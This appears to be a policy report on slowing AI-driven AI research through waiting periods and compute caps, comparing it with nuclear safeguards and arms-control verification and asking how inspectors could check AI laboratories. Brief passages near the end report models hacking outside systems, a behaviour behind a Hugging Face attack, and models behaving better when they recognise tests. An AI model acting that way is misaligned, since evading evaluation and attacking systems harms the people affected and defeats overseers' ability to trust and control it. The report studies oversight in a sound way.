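| Waiting period | Days per round | Rounds per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 | – |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 | 19% |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 | 60% |

None of these waits limits how much each new model can improve on the last. If each round would otherwise make models 1.5 times as capable on some scale, raising that to 1.65 times would cancel out the 14-day wait, and raising it to about 2.8 times would cancel out the 90-day wait. A company that must wait after each new model also has a reason to make each one a bigger improvement.

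The table also makes the rule look more effective than it would be, because real laboratories would keep working during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the latest growth model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who belongs to the group, estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the pretraining run would gain two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. All these results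 come from one group's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during the waits, yet Häggström still finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and on these estimates neither 14 nor 90 days comes close to that.

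A wait has more effect if the loop gets faster. If rounds shrank to 10 days, a 14-day wait would cut the number of rounds by 58% and a 90-day wait would cut it by 90%. A 90-day rule would allow only about four rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next, however good the models became. This is the point of Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a reactor.

The effect of a waiting period depends on when it starts and which models it covers. In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, on 8 December 2026 that combines a waiting period with a cap on research compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the wait would start at the last change to a model's weights. Until it ended, a very large developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the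 length of the wait and the size of the cap blank. It also exempts models that took less than 10^25 operations to train. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, fear that companies would do their research with these smaller models instead. A new model below the limit can probably already beat the larger, several-month-old model that the rule would allow.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed wording. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety tests. It could continue training the model during this period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance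 to fight a model that was already causing damage.

Anthropic's commitment applies to models that advance the frontier, and a treaty would have to define that term more carefully than a company's promise does. If "the frontier" means the best model in the world, a laboratory several months behind the leader never trains a model that the rule covers. A Chinese company in that position could use every new model immediately while its American rivals waited. The rule would bind companies in both countries if it compared each model with the same company's previous one. Washington would presumably insist on that, and Beijing might object that it would keep China behind.

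### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

The case for any of these limits depends on the argument that better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. This feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because good ideas may also become harder to find. A simple growth model shows how the two effects compare.

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let E be research effort. Then

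growth rate of A = k × E ÷ A^β

where k is a constant and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If a fixed team of people does all the research, E never changes and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in step with A and the growth rate becomes k × A^(1−β).

The return to research effort, r = 1/β, is the number of times software quality (A) doubles when the total research ever done doubles. It determines whether progress speeds up (r above 1) or slows down (r below 1). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, the second takes 6 × 2^(β−1) months.

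| Return r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

With r = 2, an infinite series of doublings would take only about 20 months. No physical process can complete infinitely many doublings, so something outside the model would eventually have to slow the loop. It is unclear how far the loop would get before then.

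In the model, a waiting period of T days makes research effort depend on software that is already T days old. Because the AI models available for the next T days all exist today, progress can still accelerate but can no longer become infinite in a finite time. A compute cap reduces research effort from the first day, which lengthens every doubling but does not change r. This fits Lifland and colleagues' view that a cap slows progress strongly at once, while a waiting period slows it mostly after AI has taken over the research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

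Sceptics object that researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and that some experiments take weeks however clever the researcher is. If better AI speeds up the thinking but not the experiments, research effort grows only as A^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, and progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is one half, an r of 2, which looked explosive in the table, produces steady growth.

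The size of α is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of AI progress would take roughly a 40-fold speed-up of its staff's work, about ten times the productivity gain it saw among them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eightfold. In the model above, these three estimates correspond to an α of about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33, so progress would accelerate only with a return above 5.3, 2.3 or 3, respectively. The conversion is crude because overall progress also depends on new chips, but it shows that people who agree about the feedback loop can still disagree about whether it would make progress accelerate.

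*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other factors that would slow AI progress, including the need to retrain models from scratch. It attributes about half of recent AI progress to software. It also argues that no single bottleneck is decisive, so fully automating research might still make software progress ten times as fast.

Human steering also limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. If a person has to read each result before the next experiment begins, the loop can't run faster than people read. But a company can remove this limit whenever it likes, and competition gives it a reason to. A ban on unattended research would make human steering mandatory, which may be the ban's most useful effect.

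### How much of the research AI already does

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Research doesn't speed up eightfold as a result, because writing code is only part of the work. If it took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar bottleneck model to explain why the gain in research may be much smaller than the gain in code. Kwa adds that some METR colleagues disagree with the model's assumptions.

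Surveying researchers has not worked well either. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR later assessed for itself how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. The Straits Times reported that METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

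This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, since it comes from outside the company and concerns progress instead of lines of code. It covers only one laboratory, though, and a single doubling of speed is not yet the acceleration described in the growth model, which would require the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, and sooner. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

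AI models have done less well in tests on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that in November the group gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November. Its forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues note in their analysis of the California bill that the earliest of the forecasters' median dates is May 2027. The bill's limits would take effect only in April 2027. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it is more an interpretation of that estimate than separate evidence.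 If the forecast is roughly right, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would come after the event it was meant to prevent.

### Four hard cases

The problems with each wording show up only when someone applies it to a particular day's work. The table gives the most natural reading of each, leaving aside whether an inspector could detect a breach.

| Case | Capability | Activity | Speed | Resources | Subject |
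|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent speeds up the code that runs on chips | Allowed if people approve and assist | Allowed while people take part | Arguably not with a new model | Counts towards the cap if it helps research | Probably banned if it makes training cheaper |
| A model writes training data | Allowed if people approve and assist | Allowed while people take part | Not with a new model | Counts towards the cap | Depends on what the data is for |
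| AI does safety research | Allowed unless it improves the AI unapproved | Allowed while people take part | Exempt | Exempt if capabilities gain almost nothing | Allowed unless it advances superintelligence |
| A manager approves everything unread | Probably a breach | Unclear | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Amodei lists writing faster chip code among the mundane uses of AI. A strict reading of his waiting period would still bar a new model from this work, because faster code lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. If a compute cap counts chip-hours, an agent that makes training code 30% faster gives the company 30% more research from the same allowance. A cap that counted operations would avoid this. The California bill counts operations, but Lifland and colleagues point out that it lets each developer choose how to measure them.

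Training data is harder to contain because it can leave the company. During the wait, the California bill would bar a developer from using its new model's output to materially improve its training processes. But customers could use the model immediately, and some of them are start-ups doing AI research. Lifland and colleagues worry that the start-ups' results would reach the developer. Rivals abroad could also train on the model's answers, so the wait might slow only the company that built the model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) distinguish waits that apply only inside the company from "uniform" waits that also cover outside users. A US-China rule would probably need a uniform wait, which would mean checking what customers do with a model as well as what its developer does.

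Safety research is the hardest work for a ban to handle, because few people want to forbid it and much of it also makes AI more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work against the cap. Similarly, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research pass as something else. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if people can't apply it consistently. Dropping it would make the cap simpler to enforce, but safety research would then have to compete with everything else under the cap.

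Lifland and colleagues' August proposal would require companies to publish nearly all the code and outputs of their safety work, so an auditor would check only that they had published it and would not have to judge its purpose. Companies would be less tempted to hide commercial advances in their safety work, because competitors would read about them. Beijing could also read the published work without sending anyone to California. One obvious drawback is that the work could help China build better models.

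Whether a ban allows a manager to approve every experiment unread depends on its wording. The Beijing statement calls for human approval "and assistance", and someone who only clicks a button has not assisted. Amodei's looser definition describes a loop without human "intervention and understanding", so a company's lawyer could argue that each click is an intervention. If the law required understanding, an examiner could ask the manager to explain a sample of the approved experiments. A manager who approves 500 in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The waiting period, the compute cap and the ban by subject apply whether or not anyone reads the experiments. But a company could comply with a wait or a cap and still run a loop that nobody understood, as long as it used older models or fewer chips.

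## How nuclear agreements are checked

Washington and Beijing would each want evidence that the other was obeying whichever rule they chose. Most proposals for collecting that evidence borrow from nuclear agreements, and many merge two systems that work differently. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, separates the two. In the safeguards system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear material doesn't end up in weapons. In arms-control verification, rival states check each other's weapons against a treaty they have negotiated.

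A country under full safeguards has promised to have no nuclear weapons, so diverting any material to a bomb breaks the promise. The parties to an arms-control treaty usually keep some weapons, and each side's inspectors have to count the other's without learning how they work. Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the safeguards model to computing inside a country. But the United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, which sign "voluntary offer" agreements. Under these agreements, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency selects sites only from a list that the state provides.

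### Following the material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency what material it has, where it is and how each facility works. The state must also report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the plant's plans to decide where to take measurements.

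The next step is accounting, which resembles checking a bank's books against the cash in its vault. For each part of a plant, over a set period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Checking that no nuclear material is missing is fairly easy at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in assemblies that people can count. A plant that handles powders or liquids has to rely on measurements, which have errors. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its records could be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if nobody had stolen anything. Someone who took 700 g a month would have enough for one bomb within a year, and the loss would look like measurement error.

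Seals and cameras give inspectors some record of what happens between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what moved in and out of a room. Inspectors can then leave sealed material alone and spend their time on the rest. During a visit they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them, take samples for laboratory analysis and look for damage to the seals. They rarely check everything. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, inspectors count all the fresh fuel but measure only enough of it to have a 50% chance of finding an item with most of its material missing.

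The glossary also lists ways a state might cheat, including falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, tampering with cameras and borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting both sites at once, which is one reason to treat a country's facilities as a single system.

At the end of the year, the IAEA reports its conclusions for each state to its member governments. It aims for "credible assurances" and says absolute assurance is impossible. If it finds a breach, its Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

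### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. These quantities allow for material lost during manufacture, so they differ from calculated critical masses.

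The agency also needs to detect missing material before the state can use it. Its planners start from the conversion time, which is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, quotes the IAEA's rule that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency bases its traditional timeliness goals on this rule.

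| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

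Conversion time is closely related to breakout time, the time a party needs to go from its first violation to a dangerous or decisive capability. The detection goals guarantee little warning, because in every row of the table the deadline for detection is at least as long as the slowest conversion. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making it into weapon parts almost three weeks before the next inspection.

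A real breakout would take longer than the conversion times, which leave out moving the material and assembling the weapon, and assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors may also arrive before the deadline. Still, a government that relies on safeguards needs time to react after inspectors detect a diversion, and the timeliness goals alone don't provide it. The best protection is to keep a country's material in forms that take months to convert, such as the low-enriched fuel in most power reactors.

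### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the same complex inspectors had been visiting.

The problem was mostly practical, since Iraq's agreement already covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. Inspectors could establish that Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where Iraq said it was, but they had few ways to establish that the declaration was complete.

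The IAEA faced the same problem in South Africa, but with a cooperative government. South Africa had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted to convince the world that none were left. It gave the agency access "any time, anywhere", so inspectors could reconstruct the programme's history and check that the declaration left nothing out. Such cooperation can make completeness much easier to check, but safeguards also have to work in states that don't offer it.

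In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines. It also has to let inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities and give them multiple-entry visas. The agency can then compare more kinds of evidence and, for instance, ask a country why it mines more uranium than its declared plants use. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the most significant changes in safeguards, including in how inspectors think about their work, came after 1991.

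The Additional Protocol is voluntary, however. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 182 states had full safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137, and for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. More than thirty years after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, the agency still can't rule out undeclared nuclear activities in most of the countries it inspects.

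### Seven visits or three

The first big argument over inspections in arms control was about how many to allow. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could usually detect explosions in the atmosphere, but the seismographs of the time couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

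According to TIME's chronology of the test-ban talks, Washington suggested 20 inspections in August 1960 and Moscow offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet side was willing to discuss two or three. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev a total of 30 inspections over seven years, a little more than four a year, according to the contemporary newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

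A rough calculation suggests that the difference between seven inspections and three had some significance, although the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that it could not have a "qualitative significance" for either country. Suppose that 70 unexplained tremors occurred each year and inspectors chose among them at random. They would have a 10% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test if they had seven visits, and a 4% chance if they had three. If there were ten secret tests in one year, the chances of visiting at least one of the sites would be about 68% and 37%. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which would improve the odds in both cases. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many visits they needed.

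The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, and they reached agreement after 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country monitored the others with its own equipment, such as satellites and sensors that pick up radioactive debris. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means.

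The parties could check compliance with the resulting treaty without entering each other's territory. But it still allowed underground tests, which both superpowers carried out for decades as the arms race continued.

In 1996, governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which set up a worldwide monitoring network with four kinds of station. Seismic stations register waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. An international centre receives the data and shares them with all the states that have signed. The treaty also provides for inspections at the site of a suspicious event, but nobody can order one because the treaty has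 not entered into force. The network already operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

### An experiment before the paperwork

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed another partial ban, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could accurately measure the size of a Soviet explosion from abroad. The Soviet side had more confidence in seismic measurements.

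In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range, at the Nevada Test Site in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. In the American method, technicians buried a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. From that speed, the scientists could calculate the size of the explosion and compare it with seismic readings from farther away.

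This Joint Verification Experiment gave both delegations shared data and showed that foreign scientists could work at a nuclear test site without stealing its secrets, though it did not settle every disagreement about the methods. The governments signed new verification rules for the treaty in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Panda and McKeon advise AI verification researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names the 1988 experiment as a model for such work.

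Technical work can also be ready for an agreement that is never reached. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative to study how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning their design. They proposed an information barrier, in which an instrument measures the material inside a closed container, compares the results with agreed limits, and shows the inspector only whether the object passes. Mayhew and colleagues report that the initiative lost political momentum. Its members had also not settled how each party could be sure that nobody had rigged the instrument. The 1988 experiment had an easier path because the treaty it was meant to support had already been signed.

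### Inspectors at the factory gate

The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defences could rely entirely on national technical means because they limited large objects, such as missile silos, that satellites could count. Small mobile missiles are harder to track, and by the 1980s both countries had many of them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

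Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, which they updated every six months. Soon after the treaty took effect in June 1988, inspectors from each side visited the other's listed bases to check the initial figures, and they later watched the other side destroy its missiles. The two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, which includes the treaty text. Each side could also inspect declared and formerly declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and ten times a year for the last five, or 185 visits in all.

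The most unusual inspections took place at two factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was still assembling a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could therefore watch its gates around the clock for up to 13 years, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988.

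The inspectors stayed at the gates and had no general right to look around the factory. The plant had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the main gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold such a missile. If the plant said a larger vehicle carried no missile, they could look inside, and the host had to prove that any big covered object was harmless. If the vehicle did carry a missile, they could weigh, measure and scan the container from outside. Eight times a year they could have a container opened at the front and measure the missile without taking it out.

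These rules worked because a banned missile had a minimum size and had to leave the factory in a vehicle. Inspectors could check for banned missiles at the exit and didn't need to know what else the factory made or how.

The treaty also made satellites more useful. Neither party could interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification, or hide treaty-related activities from them. For up to three years, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs of its missile shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open them and had to leave the missiles on display until 12 hours after the request.

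But the ban had no end date, while the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, it had no right under the treaty to send inspectors. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty also had a commission where the parties could discuss suspected violations. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the two countries' failure to make full use of it, and warn that such disputes become much harder to resolve once governments air them in public.

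### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty didn't cover warheads in storage, which neither side could use in a surprise attack.

Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries. The treaty therefore combined three sources of information. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed and how many were at each missile or submarine base. Between these updates, each side notified the other when it moved a missile or changed its status. Inspectors then checked some of the declarations on site.

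New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed weapons or to closed facilities. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit did work that had previously taken two inspections, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

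At the start of a Type One visit to a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts had to let them see how many warheads were on it. Because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, lying about any of them was risky, and the risk grew with the number of missiles they lied about. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile. If one in fifty did, the chance would be 18%. The system was good at deterring cheating on a scale that could change the military balance, but poor at catching a handful of extra warheads.

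New START's system of inspections and notifications ran smoothly for about nine years. The United States and Russia each carried out all 18 inspections they were allowed in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), an American government summary. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by the two countries combined.

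Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) recounts. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty over American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

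The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what a government can still know without inspectors. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it could not certify that Russia was complying, because it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) attributes this assessment to national technical means, such as satellites and other intelligence. These were evidently enough to rule out a large build-up, but not to determine whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

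New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's main limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally responded. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Moscow would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did, but without inspections or data exchanges. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, later confirmed that no treaty had replaced New START.

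The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's sites in the near future. It suggests an agreement based on remote monitoring, with countries using their own or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. The United States wants any new talks to address China's growing arsenal, but China's disarmament ambassador said the day after New START expired that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". China was never a party to the INF Treaty or New START, so neither American nor Chinese inspectors have ever counted warheads at the other country's missile bases.

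## What inspectors could do inside an AI laboratory

American inspectors at Votkinsk could work from the factory gate because a banned missile was too big to leave in a small vehicle. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a drive that someone could carry out in a pocket. To find out how a laboratory built or used a model, inspectors would have to go inside, read its records, test the model and talk to the staff.

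### Five kinds of access

On a scheduled visit, inspectors check an agreed list of items at a declared site on a known date. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects, declared or not. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with long-term access to a company, similar to an employee's. Inspectors can also interview employees, if the law protects those who report a violation. Outsiders can test a model, often over the internet, without seeing anything else in the laboratory.

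| Access | Did the model pass agreed tests? | Does a declared training run match its records? | Did people approve the research steps? | Did the laboratory report an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | Yes, if inspectors watch or repeat the tests | Yes | Partly, from a sample of approvals | Partly, if the records survive |
| Challenge inspection | Seldom, for lack of time | Yes, and it may expose an undeclared run | Partly | Yes, if inspectors arrive before anyone deletes the logs |
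| Embedded evaluator | Yes, even during training | Yes, as the run happens | Yes, by watching the work | Yes, if the company shows them its alerts |
| Protected interviews | Only if someone knows of cheating | Only if someone knows of a false record | Yes, including whether approval meant anything | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to talk |
| Outside testing | Yes | No | No | No |

Testing by outsiders is the least intrusive form of inspection, and companies already use it widely. Until recently, testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models,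 which no test of the model can reveal. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member's site. No member is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. The host can keep inspectors out of the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. A chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time, but an AI laboratory could delete a training log in seconds. A challenge inspection of a laboratory would be much more useful if copies of its records were already stored where the laboratory could not alter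 them.

Employees may know things that official records leave out. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An inspector who read only incident reports might never learn of such warnings. California law already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to American authorities. But an engineer who made the same complaint to a Chinese inspector might be accused of passing on trade secrets, and a Chinese engineer who spoke to an American could violate China's state secrets law. A treaty would have to protect these conversations explicitly, and some employees would still not trust it.

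### Evaluators inside American companies

Outside reviewers used to see mostly what a company chose to hand over. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, after Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-like access") that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that the company has no veto over METR's published analysis. Anthropic can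 still require METR to redact some sensitive information.

Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its use and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture itself but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

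METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from deep access, although it began two months before the company announced the new arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

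This access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements that no test of a finished model could have shown. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. The company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

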